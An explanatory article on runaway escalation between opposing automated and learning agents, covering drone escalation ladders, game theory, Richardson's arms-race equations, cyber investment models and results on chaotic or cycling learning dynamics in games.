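# Runaway escalation between opposing learning agents

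## What runaway escalation between learning systems would mean

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as a move from threats to strikes. In runaway escalation, the two sides' reactions to each other push the conflict further than either intended, and it continues until something outside the exchange stops it. Strategists have long feared this between rival governments. The fear now extends to software, because states and companies are handing parts of a contest to programs that react to a rival's programs. These programs often react faster than a person can follow, and they may change their own behaviour as they go. The usual examples are pricing programs, trading programs, cyber defences and armed drones.

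### Two drones and a ladder

Suppose two rival states each fly an uncrewed patrol aircraft along a disputed sea border. Neither state wants a fight. Their design teams independently give the drones the same rule, which is to always respond one step more firmly than the other aircraft acted. The steps, in order, are following at a distance, closing in, jamming the other's radio, locking on with a targeting radar, firing a warning burst and shooting to destroy. This rule may work well against a human pilot who would rather leave than fight.

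One day a gust of wind pushes the first drone towards the second. The second drone's software detects an approach and starts jamming the first, which locks on to the second. The second fires a warning burst, and the first shoots it down. The gust has led to the loss of an aircraft in four responses, and both drones followed their rule throughout.

An ordered list of this kind is called an escalation ladder. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), his ladder had forty-four rungs and six thresholds, and ran from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. An account in Prospect says Kahn wanted to disprove the idea that escalation must be an unstoppable rush to disaster, and to show that even a nuclear war might begin in increments. His picture depends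 on somebody deciding at each rung whether to climb further, whereas the two drones follow a rule.

Later researchers have mostly used escalation ladders as a rough measure of how far a simulated conflict has gone. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, discusses Kahn's ladder alongside the work of Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, who judged an act by whether it crossed a limit that both sides recognise, regardless of the act's size. Conflict can also spread to new places or new kinds of target without moving up the ladder. Strategists call this horizontal escalation, and they call movement up the ladder vertical escalation.

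### Why both sides can lose

Game theory can describe the drones' position more exactly. It defines a game as any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. We can reduce the encounter to one choice, to hold back or to press, and score each outcome, with higher scores being better. These scores are only illustrative, and the first in each pair is for drone A's side.

| | B holds back | B presses |
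|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that scores highest given what the others do. If B holds back, A scores 4 by pressing and 3 by holding back. If B presses, A scores 2 by pressing and 1 by holding back. So pressing is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. When both press, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side scores 2 when both press but would have scored 3 if both had held back.

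The scores in the table add up to different totals in different boxes, so the game is general-sum, and both sides can gain or both can lose by moving from one box to another. In a zero-sum game such as chess, the total never changes, so whatever one side loses the other wins. No outcome is worse for both players than another, so "too much escalation" has no meaning in the scores. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reflects this distinction in its definition of conflict, which covers any outcome in a game of partly shared interests that the players could have exchanged for one better for at least one of them and worse for none. Under that definition, two fishing fleets that empty a lake are in conflict, and so are two drones that both press.

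A designer who rewards a system only for beating its rival scores a general-sum situation as zero-sum, so the ruin of both sides counts as a draw. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, expect this kind of goal to cause trouble. They assume that a military AI system will aim to maximise its chance of winning, and that escalation may look like the best immediate move towards that goal, much as pressing does in the table.

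### Four ways an encounter can go

When two systems that react to each other meet again and again, their behaviour over time can take one of four courses.

- It can come to rest where the designers intended. The drones shadow each other and fly home. Threats can produce this result too. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines an uncrewed naval blockade whose software fires on any foreign craft inside a set distance. He judges it most stable when the weapons work as announced and the other side knows it, because then both know where the line is.
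- It can come to rest somewhere nobody intended. Both drones patrol with targeting radars locked on, every day, and neither state dares to switch off first.
- It can keep moving within bounds. The drones may follow a limit cycle, a repeating path from shadowing to warning shots and back. Or their behaviour may be chaotic: it never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict what comes next.
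- It can climb until an outside limit stops it, such as an empty magazine, a human being with a switch, or the destruction of one side.

Only the climb is runaway escalation in the strict sense, but a harmful stable state may do as much damage, and for longer. A climb is easier to notice. If two drones settle into permanent radar lock, nothing changes to set off an alarm, yet a single fault could turn an ordinary patrol into a shooting. A system can also move from one of the four courses to another. Hammond and colleagues point out that a small outside change, such as the arrival of one more agent, can abruptly change the whole system's pattern of behaviour.

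The most important quantity in an escalation is the loop gain, the factor by which a move grows or shrinks after both sides have reacted to it once. In April 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon each let a program set the price of the same textbook on insect genetics. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the other at 0.9983 times the first's, according to Alexander Velez-Green's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015). The loop gain is the product of the two, about 1.268, so each full round raised the price by nearly 27 per cent. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in fifty-two rounds. The textbook's price topped $23.6 million. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) reports that it stopped there because one of the sellers stepped in. If the first program had set its price at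 no more than 1.0017 times its rival's, the loop gain would have stayed below one and the price would not have climbed.

### Fixed rules and learning

Runaway escalation does not require learning. The two bookselling programs and the two drones followed fixed rules for reacting, and each pair still escalated. Learning adds a second loop on top of these reactions. Hammond and colleagues explain that actions and surroundings change whether or not agents learn, but strategies change only when agents adapt. A learning algorithm and its settings, such as how large a correction it makes after each result, control those changes in strategy.

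Learning can turn a safe pair of drones into one that runs away, without any engineer deciding on it. Suppose one drone answers any move with 0.8 of its strength and the other with 0.9. The loop gain is 0.72, so a disturbance dies away. Now suppose the software on each side finds, after a patrol, that firmer answers made the rival turn back sooner, and each raises its own figure by 0.1. After one such update the loop gain is 0.9, and after two it is 1.1, so a disturbance grows. The same mechanism can also lower the loop gain, if the software finds that firmer answers led to worse results.

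A learning agent is any system that changes its behaviour in response to results, but the timing of that learning matters a great deal. Many systems learn only in training. Their makers then freeze them, so in the field they follow fixed rules that no person wrote. The danger is that a rival at sea may behave differently from the one the system met in the simulator.

Other systems learn between deployments. After a drone returns, engineers use its records to retrain it, then send out the changed drone the next month. The rival does the same. This loop can also escalate, but slowly, and the people involved in each round could examine the trend. When a system learns during use, the whole loop can run within a single encounter, perhaps in seconds. The distinction is somewhat less clear for language models, because a model whose weights are frozen may still act differently as the record of the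 current exchange grows.

### Deliberate, accidental, inadvertent

Strategists also classify escalation by the intent of the side responsible. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which draws on cases from the First World War to Somalia in the early 1990s, distinguishes three mechanisms. Escalation is deliberate when a commander orders the drone to lock on in order to drive the rival off. It is accidental when nobody chose the act, as when a fault switches on the targeting radar. It is inadvertent when a side intends the act but doesn't foresee how the rival will take it, as when an operator sends the drone in close to photograph a hull number and the other side's software classifies the move as an attack.

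Runaway escalation can follow any of the three, since "runaway" describes what keeps the steps coming rather than how a step comes about. Analysts at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) observe that escalation easily reinforces itself whatever set it off, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

The Forge's account of 10 February 2018 fits that description. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. Israel answered with strikes on Syrian air defences and on military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. People made these decisions, presumably deliberately, but it is much less likely that anyone planned the whole sequence.

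Escalation between machines would typically be inadvertent. Each state would deploy its own rule deliberately, without foreseeing how the two rules would interact. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious objection to casual warnings about accidental war. But the historical record comes from conflicts that people had to escalate themselves, so it is less reassuring the more of those steps software takes.

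### Where the worry came from

The idea that two sides' reactions might reinforce each other is older than this software. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, put it into equations for states that arm against each other, and Hammond and colleagues cite him when they say feedback loops can cause military conflict. The worry about machines emerged in the 2010s. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a committee for robot arms control, told The Daily Beast (2013) that competing autonomous systems could escalate quickly and in ways nobody could predict.

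Velez-Green's essay of April 2015 contains an early use of the phrase "flash war", which he coined by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly a tenth within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In his scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and strike back automatically, A's defences do the same, and the growing volume of attacks trips preset thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks. Velez-Green added that even officials who notice the escalation early may not be able to stop it, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which whichever country stops hacking back first exposes itself to the other's attacks. The comparison with markets tends to hide this problem.

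Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the comparison with markets in the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and presented it to a wider audience in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published in Foreign Policy. He argued that competitors do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody can know beforehand how the algorithms will interact. A regulator can halt trading on a stock exchange, but in war there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

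Altmann and Sauer imagined a political crisis in which rival drone swarms hover close to each other and must react within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame might be enough to start a fight. They also noted that this kind of escalation requires both sides to have comparable systems, so it would not occur against an opponent who has none. Popular versions of the argument usually omit this limit.

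In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed runaway feedback as one of several "destabilising dynamics", along with cycles, chaos and sudden shifts. They noted that researchers had mostly studied simple learners in small abstract games and that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of the day.

The strongest doubts are about whether states would ever build the loop. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes mainly about nuclear weapons and finds too little evidence to judge empirically whether AI makes escalation more likely. He says many of the alarming arguments assume that governments will act against their own plain interests, since militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike limiting their own choices when a conflict might grow. He expects the risk to rise as a state becomes less confident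 that it could still retaliate after a first strike, because it will be more tempted to hand decisions to machines.

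## Mathematical models of two sides reacting to each other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, as Smith recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). His model of an arms race has two equations, one for each country, and most later analysts of arms races have thought in its terms. The same equations can describe two programs reacting to each other. They give an exact condition for whether the reactions die away or escalate, although they leave out much about how people and machines decide.

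### Richardson's equations

Let x be the first country's level of arms and y the second's. The expression dx/dt means the rate at which x is changing at a given moment. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival, and a larger k means the country arms faster for each unit of arms the rival holds. The term −ax represents restraint, because a large arsenal is tiring and expensive to keep up. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) describes a and b as "internal brakes". The constant g is grievance, the rate at which the country would arm even if neither side had any weapons. A negative g represents good will. The constants l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

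Smith points out that Richardson left the meaning of x and y open. They can stand for warships, military spending or hostility, which makes the model easy to reuse but hard to test. For two patrol drones, x and y could be how firmly each drone behaves, k and l the strength of their response rules, and a and b whatever returns each one to routine patrol.

### When the race settles and when it runs away

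The race is at rest when both rates of change are zero. Solving the two equations for that case gives the resting levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The next step is to find out whether the race returns to these levels after a disturbance. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from their resting levels. The grievances cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Every solution of this pair is a mixture of two patterns, and each pattern grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ, where

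λ = ½ [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

With the minus sign, λ is always negative, so that pattern dies away. With the plus sign, λ is negative only if (a + b)² > (a − b)² + 4kl, which simplifies to ab > kl. The race therefore settles when the product of the two restraints, ab, exceeds the product of the two reactions, kl, and runs away when kl exceeds ab.

The table gives the level of arms that each country reaches when a = b = 1, g = h = 1, and both start with none.

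| Time | k = l = 0.8 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 268 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 2,012 |

Each side's arsenal settles at 5 when the reaction is weaker, but with the stronger reaction both arsenals eventually double about every 3.5 time units.

The two cases can be very hard to tell apart early on. If k and l are 0.98, each side reaches about 9 after ten time units and eventually levels off at 50. If they are 1.02, each side reaches about 11 after ten time units and keeps growing without limit.

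The stability condition does not depend on grievance. Suppose k = l = 1.2 again, but both countries are contented, with g = h = −1. The resting level is now 5 on each side, and it is unstable. If both countries start at 6, their levels rise without limit, although neither has any aggressive intent. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is really defensiveness.

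### Taking turns, and the loop gain

Software often acts in turns, so a turn-by-turn model is useful. Suppose each side plays 1 plus a fixed multiple of its rival's last move. If the multiple is 0.8, the moves are 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on, approaching 5. If the multiple is 1.2, the moves are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 and so on, and the twentieth is about 187.

The loop gain, the product of the two multiples, is 0.64 in the first case and 1.44 in the second. In Richardson's equations the loop gain is (k/a) × (l/b), because a country whose rival permanently holds one more unit ends up with k/a more units itself. The loop gain is below one exactly when ab > kl.

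Because the loop gain is the product of the two sides' multiples, the pair may still settle when one side's multiple is above one. For example, multiples of 1.2 and 0.8 give a loop gain of 0.96, and the sides settle at 55 and 45, about ten times as high as when both multiples are 0.8.

Smith notes that three countries may be stable in every pair but unstable together. Suppose each has a restraint of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone are stable, with a loop gain of 0.36. With all three present, each faces a total reaction of 1.2 against a restraint of 1, and the arsenals grow as in the right-hand column of the table. Testing the systems only in pairs would miss this instability. A third party can also calm the others, as a peacekeeping force is meant to do. *A critique of the Richardson equations*, by Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, works through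 a case of this kind in which the conflict goes through repeated cycles instead of ending or growing without limit.

Whether the two sides settle also depends on what each reacts to. Richardson tried a model in which a country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. In that model the two sides always settle, however strong the response, because the response vanishes once they are level. He judged it inadequate as a description of nations because arms races do occur. Beckmann and colleagues tried a model in which each side responds to changes in the other's aggression and ignores its level. Both sides then return to their normal levels as long as each answers an increase with a smaller one. The drones in the earlier example had neither protection, since their rule was always to go one step beyond the other aircraft.

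### What delay does

Real reactions take time, and analysts often treat delay itself as a danger. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which every response comes late by a time τ:

dx/dt = k y(t − τ) − a x(t − τ) + g

The second country's equation has the same form. Both terms use old information, so the country responds late to its rival and also late to the burden of its own arsenal. Faria and Martynyuk proved that when ab exceeds kl, the race settles if and only if τ is below a critical value:

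τ = π [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For the stable example, with a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8, the critical delay is about 0.87 time units. With a longer delay, the arsenals begin to oscillate, one rising while the other falls. Faria and Martynyuk corrected an earlier figure from Hill, which was three times as long.

Beyond the critical delay, the outcome depends on how hostility behaves when arsenals become very large. If hostility levels off, the swings grow to a certain size and then repeat in a limit cycle. Faria and Martynyuk call this the "chronic arms race", in which build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear follow one another indefinitely. If hostility keeps accelerating as arsenals grow, no stable cycle limits the swings. They call this the "powder keg", because a technical fault or a provocation can set off exponential escalation.

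Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This is too broad, because the result depends on which term is late. Suppose that only the reaction to the rival is delayed, while restraint acts at once:

dx/dt = k y(t − τ) − a x(t) + g

Any pattern that grows or shrinks at a rate λ must now satisfy

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl e^(−2λτ)

If the pattern did not die away, the real part of λ would be zero or positive. The left side of the equation would then be at least ab in size and the right side at most kl. When ab exceeds kl, the two cannot be equal, so the race settles whatever the delay. In this case, a change by one side comes back weaker after the other reacts, so it can't build up.

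By contrast, the stable example loses stability at a delay of about 1.07 time units if each side reacts to its rival immediately but restrains itself late. Each side keeps building because its restraint still reflects the smaller arsenal it used to have. When the restraint catches up, it is too strong for current conditions, and both arsenals shrink and then grow again together in widening swings. Faria and Martynyuk hint at this distinction when they remark that undelayed terms in a country's response to its own arms usually keep the effect of other delays under control.

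In a race that is already running away, a delay in reacting to the rival slows the escalation. With k = l = 1.2, a delay of one time unit lengthens the doubling time from about 3.5 units to about 7.4. Fast software removes this delay, though speed alone doesn't make a stable pair unstable. The danger comes from combining fast reactions with slow restraint. If two programs respond to each other in tenths of a second and the only restraint on either is a supervisor who needs a minute to step in, the programs will react hundreds of times before the supervisor does.

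### Contests over cyber capability

Two models from 2026 apply similar mathematics to attackers and defenders who both use AI, and they reach quite different results.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets an attacker invest an amount A in AI and a defender an amount D. The chance of a successful breach is

q = q₀h(A) / [q₀h(A) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(A)Ds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and s is the breadth of the signals the defender can watch. The attacker's investment makes attacks more potent, which raises h, and wears down the defence, which lowers δ. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount.

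In a hypothetical example, q₀ is 20 per cent. If the attacker's AI doubles the potency of its attacks, the chance of a breach rises to 33 per cent. The defender then invests until δDs equals 3, which cuts the chance to 11 per cent. If the attacker then adapts and removes two thirds of that defence, the chance returns to 20 per cent. Both sides have now paid for AI, and the defender is no safer than at the start.

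Bono's players choose their investments to suit their own interests, and each moves gradually towards its best response. He proved that they reach the same resting point from any start, provided that their best responses are bounded and only one resting point exists. There is a single resting point where both sides invest if attack potency has diminishing returns and the defence wears away no faster than a function of the form 1/(1 + βA). If the defence wears away exponentially, several resting points may exist and the guarantee no longer holds. The attacker gives up on AI if the discount is shallow, while both sides settle into heavy spending if it is steep. The guarantee also requires small adjustments, since players who move in large steps can overshoot. Learning systems may do this if they make large corrections after each result.

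Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a race that may have no resting point at all. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, and they place their model in Richardson's family. An attacker's capability C competes with a defender's stock of prevention P, which means lasting measures such as removing dangerous permissions. With the numbers from their worked example, the equations are:

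dC/dt = C(0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

dP/dt = 0.3 − 0.5C

More prevention slows the growth of the attacker's capability, while a more capable attacker uses up prevention by opening new weaknesses. Capability (C) and prevention (P) balance at C = 0.6 and P = 1.61, but this equilibrium is a saddle point, so almost any small disturbance pushes the system away from it. If the system starts on one side of a boundary through this point, the attacker's capability decays and the danger collapses. If it starts on the other side, prevention runs out in a finite time and the danger grows without limit.

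The starting position therefore affects the outcome, whereas in Richardson's equations the coefficients alone determine it when both sides have grievances. Two defenders with the same technology and budget could end up on opposite sides of the boundary because one began a year later.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about limits. Bono's attacker competes for a prize of fixed value, pays for every unit of investment and gets less from each additional one, so it eventually stops investing. In Nagaraj and Lee's equations, capability grows in proportion to itself, without a cap. They call their parameters illustrative and name the attacker's growth rate as the biggest unknown. The models show what would need to be measured, but neither can establish which kind of race is under way.

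### How well reaction models describe real conflicts

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) makes this the central objection to the model, because its states react automatically and do not choose how much to arm or whether to attack.

In Fearon's own model, two equal, rational states decide in each period whether to add a unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as its rival. If conquest is worth enough to them, the states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, each state stops at two units. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, each stops at eleven. The race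 becomes permanent only in the limiting case where m falls to one. In a richer version, where the chance of victory varies with the balance of arms, the states may instead fight at the beginning, because building up to a stable level would cost more than it was worth.

This objection is weaker for machines than for governments. A program that follows a fixed response rule does not stop to think, so Richardson's equations may describe it better than they describe a government. A learning agent falls between the two, because it reacts by rule in the moment but changes the rule when the results are bad.

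The equations have a poor record of fitting data. Richardson's own test looked impressive but used only four data points. He took the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and plotted the yearly increase against the total. The points lay close to a straight line, which implied that spending above about £195 million was growing at a rate of 0.73 a year. That excess did roughly double every year, from £4 million to £94 million. But Smith notes that exponential growth would also appear if each country's arms industry were driving its budget from within, or if both sides were responding to somebody else.

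According to Smith, later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were among the better fits. Their military spending followed a pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Beckmann and colleagues tested the model on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, using a database that scores each reported act by how hostile or friendly it was. Each side's acts helped to predict the other's. However, a side's own accumulated hostility did not help to predict its later behaviour, although it should have if restraint worked as Richardson supposed. The fighting also peaked three times, matching planned campaigns, and the rainy season held up the troops in between. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the model is of limited use for escalation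 in war, though it may still suit arms races. For this war at least, the evidence supports the model's account of reaction better than its account of restraint, which is the part that makes a race settle.

The equations also allow x and y to grow forever, which no real quantity can do. Smith observes that exponential growth could end in war or bankruptcy. Beckmann and colleagues suggest interpreting endless growth as the crossing of a threshold, such as the outbreak of open fighting. Alternatively, they suggest adding a cap, in which case x and y rise to the cap and stay there.

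When escalation has a cap, a stable pair can still settle close to it. We can number the six steps of the drones' ladder from 1 (following) to 6 (shooting to destroy) and treat them as equally spaced, though this is a crude assumption. Two drones that each play 1 plus 1.2 times the other's last move pass step 6 on the fifth move. Two drones that use 0.8 instead are stable by every test above, but they settle at step 5, where they fire warning bursts at each other.

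## What game theory proves about agents that learn against each other

Richardson's equations keep each side's response rule fixed. When both sides learn, each adapts to an opponent whose rule keeps changing. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly by asking whether the players end up at a Nash equilibrium. In many games they cycle or behave chaotically instead. But players can fail to settle without escalating, and in some games they settle on the dangerous outcome.

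### Four learning rules

Suppose that each night a drone patrols either the north or the south channel, and a smuggler's boat uses one of the two. The drone scores 1 if they pick the same channel, and otherwise the boat scores 1. The game is zero-sum, and in its only equilibrium each side picks north at random half the time. Most research on learning in games uses one of four rules or a close variant.

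- In fictitious play, a player keeps a tally of its rival's past moves and plays the best response to that tally. If the boat has gone north on seven nights out of ten, the drone goes north.
- In gradient ascent, a player makes a small change to its strategy in whichever direction raises its expected score. If the boat goes north with probability 0.7, the drone's expected score has a slope of 0.4 in its own probability of going north. With a step size of 0.1, the drone raises that probability by 0.04.
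- In multiplicative weights, a player gives each action a weight and picks actions in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how well the action would have scored. With equal weights and a learning rate of 0.1, a night on which north would have scored 1 multiplies north's weight by about 1.105. Its probability rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent.
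- In Q-learning, a player keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. If the estimate for north is 0.5 and north then scores 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.55. Fuller versions also count the value of the situation to which an action leads.

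With very small steps, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamic, which biologists use to model evolution. The replicator dynamic changes an action's probability p at the rate p × (the action's score − the player's average score). Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) explain in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* that this dynamic is a weighted form of gradient ascent with tiny steps, and that Q-learning adds only a term for exploration. Results about one rule therefore often apply to the others, at least in small games.

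### Two players who spiral outwards

The simplest failure involves two numbers. One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be as small as possible. The other chooses y and wants xy to be as large as possible. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, then:

new x = x − ηy

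new y = y + ηx

To find out whether they approach the equilibrium, we can square the new values and add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), wherever the players start. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent a step and doubles in roughly 139 steps. The table shows two players who start at x = 1 and y = 0.

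| Steps | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 63 (about one full circle) | 1.37 |
| 139 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 145 |

Each player moves in the direction that helps it against the rival's current value. But the rival moves at the same time, so each step is slightly out of date, and these errors push both players outwards.

The growth depends on the step size. With steps of 0.01, the distance takes nearly 14,000 steps to double. If learning is continuous, the players circle at a constant distance. If they take turns, they also circle without spiralling outward, and other changes to the algorithm can bring them to rest.

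Limits on x and y also stop the growth. If both must stay between −1 and 1, the spiral widens until it reaches those limits. Each value then swings back and forth between them indefinitely.

### Cycles and chaos

Circling is typical of zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in which a player favours the strategy that would have scored best so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme strategies. The family includes multiplicative weights and a version of gradient ascent, and the two players may use different rules. If learning is continuous and the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In other zero-sum games, the players can come to rest only if there is a single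 equilibrium in which each plays one fixed action.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the drone and the boat go north. The replicator dynamic keeps p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. If the drone starts at 0.9 and the boat at 0.5, this quantity stays at 0.0225, so each probability keeps swinging between 0.1 and 0.9. Yet each side's average score approaches one half, the same as at equilibrium. Each side's regret, the gap between its average score and the score it would have had with the best single action throughout, also shrinks to zero. Regret is a standard measure of how well an algorithm learns. If the steps are not tiny, a quantity like the one above drifts and the swings widen, as they do in the xy game. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) describes this as a slow rise in the system's "energy".

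General-sum games can have cycles that draw the players in. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963; published more widely in 1964) gives the classic example. We can adapt it to two patrol drones that each choose between shadowing, jamming and locking on with radar, in increasing order of firmness. Drone A scores 1 when it matches B. Drone B scores 1 when it is one step firmer than A, or when it shadows while A locks on. All other scores are zero. At the only equilibrium, each drone chooses each action a third of the time.

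Under fictitious play, the drones never settle into a stable mix of postures. Both start by shadowing, then B begins to jam and A does the same. B then locks on, and A follows. When B drops back to shadowing, A does too, and the cycle repeats. Each spell is longer than the last, because a longer record takes longer to outweigh. The ratio of each spell's length to that of the one before approaches about 1.47, the solution of r³ = r² + 1. The recorded share of each posture therefore keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent. The spells in which both drones have locked on also grow longer without limit.

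In this cycle, one of the drones scores in every round, so their combined score is 1, higher than the average of two thirds at equilibrium. If the scores don't count the danger of two armed aircraft holding each other in radar lock, neither agent has a reason to leave the cycle.

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) worked out which cycles of this kind persist. They drew a map of all combinations of actions, with an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. If the arrows form a cycle with no way out, as in Shapley's example, that cycle attracts learners under both fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, whatever the exact scores. They also found a fast test for other cycles, and proved that a cycle stable under either rule is also stable under the other. An analyst who knew how both sides rank the outcomes could therefore find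 these cycles without simulating any learning, though in a real rivalry the other side's ranking is usually secret.

Chaos can arise in games that are just as small. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) applied the replicator dynamic to rock-paper-scissors. When a tie was worth nothing, the players' strategies followed regular paths. When a tie gave one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, some starting points led to regular paths and others to chaotic ones. The two kinds were so finely interwoven that nobody could predict which one a given starting point would produce. In the most chaotic case measured, a tiny initial difference doubled about every eleven time units. The players still earned the equilibrium score on average, but their scores in single rounds varied more than at equilibrium.

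When Sato and colleagues changed the value of ties so that the game was no longer zero-sum, the players gradually began to play almost nothing but rock for a while, then almost nothing but paper, then scissors. They stayed with each move longer as time went on.

Galla and Farmer (2011) asked whether such behaviour is unusual in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They generated two-player games with 50 possible moves and random scores. Both players learned by a rule similar to multiplicative weights, except that they gradually forgot old results. The players settled when the game was close to zero-sum and they forgot quickly. Their play tended to become chaotic when memory was long and the two sides' scores were unrelated.

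The fading memory constantly pulls the probabilities back towards an even mix, much like the restraint term in Richardson's equations. This explains the apparent contradiction with the theorem that learners keep circling in zero-sum games.

In some of Galla and Farmer's chaotic cases, a move could be almost impossible for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then become highly probable in a burst. This matters for safety because someone who watched only the quiet period would have no reason to expect the move.

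Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the same model and found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a single resting point shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appeared only as the loss of memory approached zero, but with three or more players it appeared over a range of memory settings. When the players' interests were partly aligned, there were usually several possible resting points instead of chaos.

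A serious limit of these results is that they describe random games, in which the score for one action is unrelated to the score for the next. Neighbouring steps on an escalation ladder probably have related consequences, so real contests may be easier to learn than random games. Sanders and colleagues also relied on approximate calculations for large numbers of players, because a game in which ten players each have ten actions already has a hundred billion scores.

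Giving the agents more information about each other does not necessarily help them reach equilibrium. Fujimoto and colleagues let each agent choose its action based on what both had done in the previous round. In two-action zero-sum games with no fixed best action, this left the equilibrium unchanged but made it unstable, so the agents moved away from it and spent more and more time near the extremes.

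### What no learning rule can guarantee

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that a broad class of learning rules, called uncoupled, cannot always find the equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player may use its own scores and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' scores. This condition is natural for rivals, who can observe each other's actions more easily than each other's scores.

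Part of their proof uses a game in which three players each have two actions. The first player wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose an uncoupled rule led to equilibrium in this game and every similar one, and the first player shifted to choosing one action 51 per cent of the time while the others stayed at 50.

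Changing only the third player's scores gives a slightly different game in which this new position is the equilibrium. In that game the first player must stay at 51 per cent. It can't see the third player's scores, so it can't tell the two games apart and must stay at 51 per cent in the original too. The same argument applies to the other two players. No player therefore has any tendency of its own to return to equilibrium, which in Richardson's terms means that every player's restraint is zero. The growth rates of small disturbances then add up to zero. They would all have to be negative for the equilibrium to be stable, so the rule fails.

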